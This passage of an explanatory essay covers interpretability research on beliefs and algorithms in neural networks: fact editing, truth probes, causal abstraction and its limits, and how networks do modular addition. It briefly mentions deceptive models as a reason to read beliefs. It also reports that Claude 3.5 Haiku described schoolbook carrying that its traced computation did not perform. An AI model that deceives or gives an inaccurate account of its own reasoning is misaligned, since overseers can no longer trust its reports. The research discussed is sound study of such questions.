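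In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to change a single fact in a language model by editing its weights. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so it no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activations a few at a time. Outside the last layer, certain activations in a middle layer did most to bring "Paris" back. When they changed weights in that middle layer, the model answered "Rome" and advised people who wanted to see the tower to travel to Rome. Their method treats part of the layer as a memory of the same general kind as the one for the hotel and the train, but far larger.

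This looks like losing one belief and gaining another, which people can do according to step 2. But Chalmers points out that the change is fragile. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the altered model does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", though a person who believed the tower was in Rome could. Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that the layers picked out by restoring activations were not especially good places to change a fact. So a successful change does not prove that the researchers have found where the model stored the fact.

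### Conditions for a belief

Researchers usually look for active judgements with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read some property from a network's activations. One might train a probe on true and false sentences and conclude that the model represents truth if the probe can tell them apart. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this is too easy, and propose four conditions that an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

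- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the answers, the state mostly marks true sentences as true.
- Coherence: it treats "A and B" the same as "B and A", and if it marks a sentence as true it marks the negation as false.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in a way suited to a belief, when it produces its answer.

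Herrmann and Levinstein draw on earlier experiments rather than reporting a new one. In one of these, they tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

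Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark also pushed activations from the "true" side to the "false" side, and vice versa, to see whether the model's answers about the sentences changed. If such an intervention reliably makes the answers worse, that is evidence that the model uses the direction, and a probe alone can't provide such evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein add a harder example. Suppose a model's advice for rain is to take an umbrella. Pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity should change the advice to something else, such as a newspaper.

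We also do not know what else determines the model's answers. A deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but the two would give different answers, so researchers cannot always know in advance how changing a belief should affect a model's answers. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the uniformity condition is partly a matter of convenience. A model might keep track of truth in a different way for each subject, which would make its beliefs hard to find but would hardly show that it had none.

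### From concepts to thoughts

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would go beyond detecting truth and list a model's beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence as they change. An entry for a model playing chess might list the goal of winning and a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. No such system exists, and his paper contains no experiment.

He argues that finding the concepts in a model is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the complete proposition is known, the model might believe it, want it to be true or only be supposing it. Sparse autoencoders are limited because they mostly find concepts. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have used probes to identify which name belongs with which country, so they can read off a whole proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy".

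Chalmers thinks a network can have such attitudes without being built out of them, so he does not accept that distributed storage rules out belief. He also offers a weaker notion for people who doubt that machines have minds, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. The weaker notion makes the project easier to begin, but success with it would not show that a model has beliefs in the sense that Ramsey and his colleagues denied.

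### A workspace in a language model

Cognitive scientists use global workspace theory to explain which of a person's thoughts are active at a given moment. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic and unconscious, but a small amount of information enters a "workspace" that makes it available to many other processes at once. We can report this information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

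In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic claimed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to have found something that works in a similar way in language models. They used a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each of its internal values changes slightly. If an increase of 0.1 along some direction raises the model's score for the word "spider" by 0.3, the entry for that pair is 3. The lens averages such effects over many contexts to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space, and argue that it has five properties of a workspace.

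Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) associates conscious access in people with several properties, including the ability to describe what we are thinking. A model's ability to report what is in its J-space is not very surprising, because the lens selects representations by their effect on the model's output. Evidence that the model also reasons with these representations, or can control them, is more informative, because selecting them this way does not guarantee either.

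The lens measures causes, so it is better evidence than a probe that only reads activations. But it averages over many contexts, so it does not show what effect a representation had in any one of them. If a model concluded that the butler was lying while "hotel" was in its J-space, we would still have to remove "hotel" and see whether the conclusion changed. Being ready to mention a concept is also not the same as believing a proposition, for the reason Chalmers gives.

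Anthropic invited comments from outside scientists, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the two helped develop the theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Whether a workspace would make a model conscious is a separate question. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an openly available model, concludes that the result does not show whether the model has experiences.

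## The same-or-different task and what it takes to implement an algorithm

Most of the experiments on beliefs looked for one internal state at a time. A procedure is harder to find because it involves several states that have to affect one another in the right way. Psychologists face this problem with a task that David Premack introduced in 1983. You see two pairs of objects and say whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. The answer is yes for two circles and two squares, because the objects within each pair match. It is also yes for a circle with a square and a star with a moon, because the objects within each pair differ. It is no for two circles and a star with a moon, because only the circles match.

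Chimpanzees and two-year-old children succeed only with some help from symbols, and pigeons have not shown that they can do the task at all. Some researchers concluded that it requires rules for handling symbols, and that a neural network could not learn it in a way that carries over to new objects. Networks have since done so, but they may not use the procedure the psychologists had in mind:

1. Compare the objects in the first pair.
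2. Compare the objects in the second pair.
3. Check whether the two comparisons gave the same result.

The posits here are the results of the first comparison (step 1) and the second comparison (step 2). A network could give every answer correctly without containing either result.

### A network built to follow the algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network whose weights they chose by hand so that it follows these steps. It has four inputs, two layers of four units, and one output. Suppose that a circle is 0 and a square is 1, and that the inputs are a, b, c and d. The units of the first layer are

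a − b, b − a, c − d, d − c

with any negative value replaced by zero. If a and b match, the first two units are both 0, and if they differ, one of them is 1. Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the last two. Then p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and q does the same for the second pair.

The four units of the second layer compute p − q, q − p, p and q, again replacing negative values with zero. The output adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others. An output of zero or less means yes, and anything above zero means no.

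| First pair | Second pair | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | yes |
| matches | differs | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
| differs | matches | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
| differs | differs | 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 | yes |

The paper appears to give the last two weights as +0.99. This must be a slip, because the total would then be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly answer no. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) subtract both terms in the larger network this one comes from. A single minus sign would be enough for circles and squares, but not if we add a triangle with the value 2. For a circle and a square followed by a circle and a triangle, p is 1, q is 2, and the answer should be yes. Subtracting both terms gives the right answer, since 1 − 0.99 − 1.98 = −1.97. Adding the first and subtracting the second gives 1 + 0.99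 − 1.98 = 0.01, so the network would wrongly answer no.

We also need an interchange intervention to test whether the network makes the two comparisons, because it could give the right answers without making them. We run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of its activations with those from another input, the source. Let the base be square, circle, square, square. The first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is no, and the first layer is (1, 0, 0, 0). Let the source be square, square, circle, square. The answer is again no, and the first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1).

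We copy the last two units from the source into the run on the base. The first layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), so p and q are both 1, the total is −1.98 and the network outputs yes. The algorithm gives the same result if we keep its first comparison from the base and take its second from the source, since both are then "different". The network outputs no for each input on its own, so the yes cannot be a copy of its output for either one.

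### Causal abstraction

A causal abstraction is a mapping under which interventions on an algorithm and on a network have matching effects. In the simplest kind, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, and no unit belongs to two groups. Some units may belong to none, like the whole second layer of the hand-built network. A rule translates the values in each group into a value of the variable. For the first comparison, the rule is that the result is "same" if the first two units are equal. The mapping is a causal abstraction if, for every intervention on the groups,

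translation of (the network's state after the intervention) = the algorithm's state after the matching intervention

This excludes the idle lamp on the lookup table. Like Davies's mirror constraint, it also requires that the state for one posit can change while the others stay the same.

The number of interventions in a complete check grows quickly. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so each variable has 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of a base and a source. Changing both comparisons from different sources adds 531,441 more. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues confirmed by computer that their hand-built network passes. For most networks, researchers can only test a sample of interventions. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing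 would score 50 per cent.

### Why the activations need rotating

Looking for a separate group of units for each comparison usually fails in trained networks. Training rewards correct answers, whether or not each comparison has its own units, and the next layer can use a weighted sum of units as easily as a single unit.

Suppose that a trained network has two units with these values:

unit 1 = 0.8p − 0.6q

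unit 2 = 0.6p + 0.8q

When the base has p = 1 and q = 0, its units are (0.8, 0.6). When the source has p = 0 and q = 1, its units are (−0.6, 0.8). We want to copy q from the source without changing p. Copying unit 1 gives (−0.6, 0.6), or p = −0.12 and q = 0.84, which transfers most of q but also nearly erases p. Copying unit 2 gives (0.8, 0.8), or p = 1.12 and q = 0.16, which hardly changes q. Neither copy works because each unit depends on both comparisons.

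But p is 0.8 times unit 1 plus 0.6 times unit 2, and q is −0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.8 times unit 2. If we plot the activations as points, computing p and q amounts to rotating the axes. We can then replace q alone and rotate back to the original axes, which gives (0.2, 1.4), the activation for p = 1 and q = 1. A function that re-describes a layer in this way is called an alignment map. It has to be reversible, so that every change in the new description corresponds to a change in the units.

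Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so researchers use a method called distributed alignment search to learn it:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many of the new coordinates will stand for each variable. Start with an arbitrary rotation.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activations.
3. Copy the coordinates for one variable from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the remaining layers finish.
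4. Make the same exchange in the algorithm, and compare its answer with the network's.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat with new inputs.

Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on inputs they did not use to learn the rotation. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, earlier work had failed to match groups of units in a trained network to the same-or-different algorithm, but rotating a layer was enough to reveal the match. This is weaker evidence that the network makes the two comparisons than it looks, because the search compares only final answers and so will accept any map that produces them, whatever the network was doing before.

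### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers had already argued that a system can match an algorithm too easily. In 1988 Hilary Putnam considered the view that an object implements a program if its physical states can be mapped onto the program's states in the right order. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B and A. A rock warming in the sun is in a different physical state at each of three moments. If we define A as "the first or the third of these states" and B as "the second", the rock has gone through A, B and A. Any program that runs without inputs can be treated in the same way. John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If Putnam and Searle were right about what implementation requires, it would be uninformative to say that the brain runs a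 program.

Chalmers replied in 1996 that these mappings fit only what actually happened. A program also determines what would have happened from other states, and Putnam's definition of A and B does not cover this. Chalmers noticed that requiring the mapping to cover those other states would still not be enough, since an object with a clock and a dial could meet that requirement for any program without inputs. He therefore also required the program's state to have several components, each matched to a separate part of the object, with the parts affecting one another as the program specifies. To implement a program with 20 yes-or-no components, an object must be disposed to move from each of 1,048,576 possible states to the right successor, which a rock is most unlikely to do.

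Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, but the alignment map brings the problem back. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the same-or-different task with two internal states. One records whether the first pair matches. The other computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, and the output copies it. So the record of the first pair, like the lamp, has no effect on the output, and nothing in the circuit makes the second comparison.

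Yet the second pair matches exactly when the two states agree, for example when the first pair matches and the final answer is yes. So we can re-describe the circuit by keeping the first state and replacing the second with "whether the two states agree". This map is reversible, and under it the circuit has both comparisons, with all the right effects. But to switch the first comparison and leave the second as it is, we have to switch the idle first state and also switch the final answer ourselves, so the algorithm's causal structure is partly in our instructions for intervening.

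### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen very generally. If we allow any reversible alignment map, a network matches every algorithm for its task, provided that:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list is endless. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
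- From each layer, some activation would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give every variable its own unit in a suitable order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a language model with random weights will almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding in computer arithmetic.

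In rough outline, the proof relies on every input having its own activation, which lets a map give each input a code number and write it into every new coordinate. In a layer with two coordinates, input 5 might become (5, 5) and input 9 might become (9, 9). The first coordinate can now stand for any variable we like, because it identifies the input and so determines the variable's value. If we copy the first coordinate from input 9 into the run on input 5, we get (9, 5). No input produces this pair, so we can have the map turn it back into an activation from which the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm requires. Such an activation is always available, because activations vary continuously and the listed inputs use only a tiny part of them.

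A map of this kind is a lookup table with an entry for each combination of base and source. Whoever builds it has to work out the algorithm's output for each combination and enter it in the table.

### What happened in practice

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity on networks for the same-or-different task. Each network had three layers of 16 units and answered more than 99 per cent of questions correctly. Maps that were rotations matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were no longer available there in a simple form. A more flexible kind of map, a reversible neural network, matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer. The same kind of map also scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

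For one algorithm, whose only internal variable is a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent with every map. In a follow-up experiment, a map trained on only 1,000 interventions reached over 99 per cent on those same interventions, but with 1,280,000 it did not get above 55 per cent, even on the ones it had trained on. The researchers also ran 1,280,000 different inputs through the network and found no two with the same activation, so the network had not lost the information. The map probably failed because it was too small to be the lookup table that the proof describes.

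They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They chose an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the person named first or second is giving. If the first is giving, the answer is the second name, and otherwise it is the first. They used four models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet with flexible maps, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100 per cent on all four before training, when their weights were still random.

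This is possible even for a model that cannot do the task, because the map can make an intervention with a different source produce a new activation that leads to the right name. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the intervention changes nothing, and the untrained model gives its usual poor answer. The interventions therefore make the model better at the task than it is by itself, and the improvement must come from the map.

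Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. A rotation was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

### Newman's objection

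The theorem resembles Newman's objection that we learn little more from a claim about structure alone than how many things there are. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the relations between things in the physical world, not what those relations are. Suppose Russell claims that some relation links one thing to a second and the second to a third. This is true of a cup, a coin and a letter, because we can define a relation that holds only from the cup to the coin and from the coin to the letter. We could do the same with any other three objects. Russell admitted that Newman was right.

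Newman's relation is only a list of pairs, and so is a map that assigns an activation to every combination of inputs. Both results depend mainly on size, since Newman needs enough objects and Sutter and colleagues need enough units. The theorem is not quite as empty, because the interventions change the network's answers, whereas moving the cup does nothing to the letter. But these changes mainly show that the remaining layers can produce every answer, which we could have assumed.

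Structural realists usually answer Newman by saying that only some relations count, such as those that exist in nature independently of how we describe things. A defender of causal abstraction likewise needs to say which maps count.

### Several algorithms for two shapes

Even if we rule out strange maps, a network may match more than one algorithm. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match one network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of it.

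The same-or-different task has such rivals if the only objects are circles and squares, because the answer is then yes exactly when the number of squares is even. A network could count the squares without comparing any objects. It could also compare the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then check whether the two results agree. These procedures give the same answer to all 16 questions, just as Quine's equivalent grammars generate the same sentences. With a rotation, we might learn which comparisons a particular network makes, but with an unrestricted map we would find all of them, whether or not the network makes them.

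The algorithms disagree once we add a triangle. If a circle and a square are followed by a circle and a triangle, the original algorithm answers yes. Comparing the first object with the third and the second with the fourth gives one match and one difference, so that algorithm answers no. The algorithm that counts squares also answers no, since there is only one. The original algorithm describes what we meant by the task, and the others happen to work when there are only two kinds of shape.

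### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to allow only rotations and other linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of units. This restriction is reasonable because the next layer can use weighted sums directly. Researchers have found linear codes for sentiment, syntax, truth and much else. Neuroscientists often impose the same restriction when they relate brain activity to a model.

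But networks do not have to store information this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol has a direction, and its position in the sequence determines the size of the value along that direction. If the first position contributes 1 and the second contributes 0.1, the sequence AB gives 1 for A and 0.1 for B, while AA gives 1.1 for A. We can identify the second symbol from the decimal places, but not with a weighted sum. The networks plainly store the second symbol, but a researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss it. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no clear case of this kind in an ordinarily trained large language model, though some features in such models need more than one dimension.

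Linear maps are also less restrictive than they sound. Sutter and colleagues exchanged half of the 1,024 new coordinates in a layer of the largest Pythia model. Choosing which 512 dimensions to exchange means setting 512 × 512, or about 262,000, independent numbers. They found that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself, so a rotation may also learn part of the task. Linear maps can also pick out spurious features, which the network does not normally use.

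Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma because a linear map may miss an algorithm the network implements, while a more flexible one may find an algorithm it doesn't, and they see no principled point at which to stop in between. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise or how long a description it needs. Dennett's test for real patterns suggests a similar rule for maps, that the map and the algorithm together should be shorter to state than a list of the network's answers. The lookup table in the proof would clearly fail this test, but in less extreme cases we would still have to decide how much extra complexity to accept for a better match.

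### Asking what the states represent

Another proposal is that a system implements an algorithm only if its states represent the right things. Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". On this view, the idle circuit does not follow the three steps, because nothing in it represents whether the second pair matches.

To use this as a restriction on maps, we need to know what a state represents before we choose the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider three conditions for a state to represent that two faces have the same expression. The state must carry information about whether they do, the system must use that information in the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Once we have a causal abstraction, the first two conditions are easy to meet, because the state varies with the faces and changing it changes the answer. States found with an unrestricted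 map also meet them, so these two conditions do not rule out such maps.

Suppose a network follows the three steps except that it treats one particular pair of different faces as a match, and so gets some questions wrong. We would naturally say that it misrepresents those faces as the same. But the network perfectly fits another algorithm, whose second step is "check whether the faces match or are that particular pair", and under that algorithm it has made no mistake. To say that the network is in error, we have to prefer an algorithm that fits it slightly less well.

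We might prefer it because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them. These are sensible reasons, but they concern how the system learns and what it does elsewhere. An account of representation can restrict the maps if it includes such facts. If it includes only a state's causes and effects, it depends on the map it was supposed to restrict.

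### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation so that any reversible map is allowed in principle. They accept a consequence that others try to avoid, that a network may then implement every algorithm for its task. They think this is still worth knowing, because we can use each map to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but that few claims of implementation explain much. On their account, someone who objects that the idle circuit does not "really" follow the three steps is objecting that the three steps are a bad explanation of it.

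They judge an explanation by whether it helps us predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child has solved the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we think she follows the three steps. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to solve it with shapes and arrows. If she fails, we were wrong about her, or at least wrong that her second comparison is about sameness in general. An explanation that only fits her past answers gives us no basis for predicting how she will do with arrows.

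An experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows that this standard can separate cases that the theorem treats alike. In their main tests with Juana and Kristi, the map's training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When they tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, a flexible map still scored 100 per cent, and a rotation did reasonably well. The maps for the random model had apparently learned how to handle particular names, whereas those for the trained model had found something that the model itself applies to any name.

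The result resembles the successful predictions that realists cite in favour of atoms. A map with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit the interventions it was trained on without corresponding to anything in the network. It would be surprising if the map also worked for names that were not in its training data, unless the network processed all names in the same way. An instrumentalist can accept the test without concluding that the variable exists, but can no longer say that we could have found any variable we liked in the network.

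Researchers can also predict what a network will do without any intervention. In 2025 Jing Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find variables in language models, then predicted how well the models would do on altered versions of a task. One task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. The variables helped to predict the models' performance in cases where other methods could fail. Roughly, a model answered correctly when it handled the new question with the procedure it already used.

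The standard has limits. The result depends on which changes the researchers think to try, since the untrained model passed the test with new sentences and failed only with new names. The test with new names also does not show that the trained model stores its variable linearly, because the flexible map did even better than the rotation. Two algorithms that agree on every new input we try will both pass, as all three procedures for circles and squares would if we never showed the network a triangle.

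## Addition in trained networks

Researchers have worked out in some detail how one small network adds. It adds modulo 113, meaning the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0. Hours on an ordinary clock add modulo 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually answered almost all the other pairs correctly, so it wasn't just storing the answers from its training. They concluded that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

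### Adding on a clock

Each hour on a clock is 30 degrees, so measured clockwise from 12, the number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Adding the two angles gives 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The network doesn't store an angle in degrees. It stores the angle's cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. For 10 these are 0.5 and −0.87, and for 3 they are 0 and 1. Two standard formulas give the cosine and sine of the total:

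cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Here the answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

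With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. If we add a second circle to the clock, on which each hour is 150 degrees, the right answer scores 2 in total, its neighbours score 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 1. In the trained network, if all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

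### Evidence from the weights and from removing parts

Nanda and colleagues started with the weights, rather than searching for a map that would make the network fit this procedure. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves of 56 different frequencies, and a random list would need all of them. The weights that encode the input numbers had sizeable waves at only six frequencies, and later layers used five of those.

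They also checked the formulas. The cosine formula requires the network to combine two products with coefficients equal in size and opposite in sign. At one of the five frequencies, the coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. The sine formula requires equal coefficients, and both were 44.1. It is hard to see why a network that added in some other way would match the formulas so closely.

They then removed parts of the network's calculation, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network's error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent. In the layer that feeds the scores, ten directions carry the cosines and sines. Keeping only those ten halved the error. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. By contrast,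 removing the idle lamp from the lookup table would not have changed the table's answers.

During training, the network first memorised its training examples and got the other pairs wrong. After about 10,000 rounds, it quite suddenly began to get the others right, a pattern researchers call grokking. But it had been coming to rely on the five frequencies since about round 1,400. From then on, removing them did more and more damage to its answers on the training examples, while the unaltered network's performance hardly changed. Someone who recorded only the answers would have missed the new procedure for some 8,000 rounds. An intervening variable that merely summarised the answers could not have revealed this earlier change, so the angles look much more like a hypothetical construct that turned out to exist.

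### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can put numbers on a circle without adding the angles in this way. They trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found a second procedure, which they called the pizza because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge.

The pizza procedure averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), which lies in the direction of 15 degrees. The point halfway between 0 and 1 also lies at 15 degrees, though much further from the centre. The point halfway between 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. The halfway points of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on this line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network then has to double the angle to get the answer, since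 twice 15 degrees is 30 and twice 195 is 390, which is the same direction as 30.

The network can double an angle roughly by using absolute values, that is, by ignoring minus signs. Two units that replace negative values with zero are enough to compute an absolute value. If the halfway point is (x, y), the network can compute

|x| − |y| = 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = (0.317 − 0.183) / 1.414 = 0.095

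The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at about 27 degrees. The nearest number on the clock is 1, at 30 degrees, so the answer is right even though the doubling is approximate. The trained networks used a more complicated version of this method with the same effect.

Unlike the clock procedure, the pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The points for 1 and 7 are opposite, as are those for 2 and 8, so the halfway point of each pair is the centre of the circle. The first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10, but the procedure cannot tell these sums apart from the centre alone. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. In the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely, one circle alone gave 32.8 per cent correct answers, and three circles gave 91.4 per cent. With three more circles, on which the nearly opposite numbers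 sit close together, the network was always right.

Because of this weakness, researchers can tell the two procedures apart without looking at a single weight. In the pizza, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum on the clock | Steps apart | Score of the right answer, clock | Score of the right answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
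| 10 + 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |

One of the networks showed this dependence clearly, and another hardly did. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the first network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

Whether a network learned the clock or the pizza depended largely on attention. In a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, attention controls how much to draw from each input. It also makes it easy to multiply two inputs, which only the clock requires. As Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened attention, networks switched from the clock to the pizza at a fairly definite point.

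Both networks answer every question correctly, so they pose the same problem as Quine's two grammars. But here there seems to be a fact about which procedure each network follows, and researchers can look for it in the scores, the effects of removing a circle, and the weights.

### One procedure or two?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza differ less than they seem to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when you divide it by 7, and 10 when you divide it by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number in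 the range that fits both.

This does not work exactly for 59 or 113, which are prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, each unit responds to a group of numbers that are close together on one of the circles, and the circles order the numbers so differently that the groups have only the right answer in common. They trained networks with one to four layers and found that in most of them they could replace the units with simple waves without losing accuracy. When they used 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use circles that divide the numbers into exact groups. That is good evidence for the comparison with the theorem. But this description is too general to settle whether a network multiplies or averages, which is the difference between the clock and the pizza.

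Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that there are two procedures. They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the inputs to the units of the first layer after attention. In both networks, the points for all the sums filled the disc that averaging produces, and the units responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle, which was supposed to identify the pizza procedure. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

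This is a serious challenge to the clock account, including the version in Nanda and colleagues' paper. But two networks can share a first step and differ later, and Zhong and colleagues found that the two networks' final scores depended on distance in different ways.

Researchers disagree about how a network gets from two angles to their total, but none of them doubts that the circles exist. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them "a robust empirical regularity", and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats them as established. As with Perrin's molecules, the posit has so far outlasted part of the theory about how it works. But it does not apply to every network that can do the task. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and what the rest do is largely unknown.

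### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three mid-sized models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number. The other parts are circular, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models add using a method similar to the clock.

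On the circle of 100, each number is 3.6 degrees from the next, so 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 64 is at 230.4. The total is 327.6 degrees, which is the position of 91. On the circle of 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 64 is at 144. The total is 396 degrees, or 36 degrees past a full turn, which is the position of 1, the last digit of 91. A model that works like this can add 27 and 64 without carrying. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activation with the nearest point on the helix, the models kept much of their ability to add, so the models do use the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not say exactly how the models combine two helices into one.

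In another study from 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

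The model presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately, so its description is poor evidence that it carries when it adds. Anthropic's account also has a weakness, because the researchers traced the paths through a more readable approximation of the model, which may leave out some of what the model does. But both studies suggest that a language model might add two-digit numbers correctly without carrying.

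### A variable that controls the tens digit

Other researchers have looked for a carry directly. In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues published a set of tests for interpretability methods. One test was to find the schoolbook carry in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. Distributed alignment search with a rotation, the method that revealed the two comparisons in the same-or-different task, did not find it.

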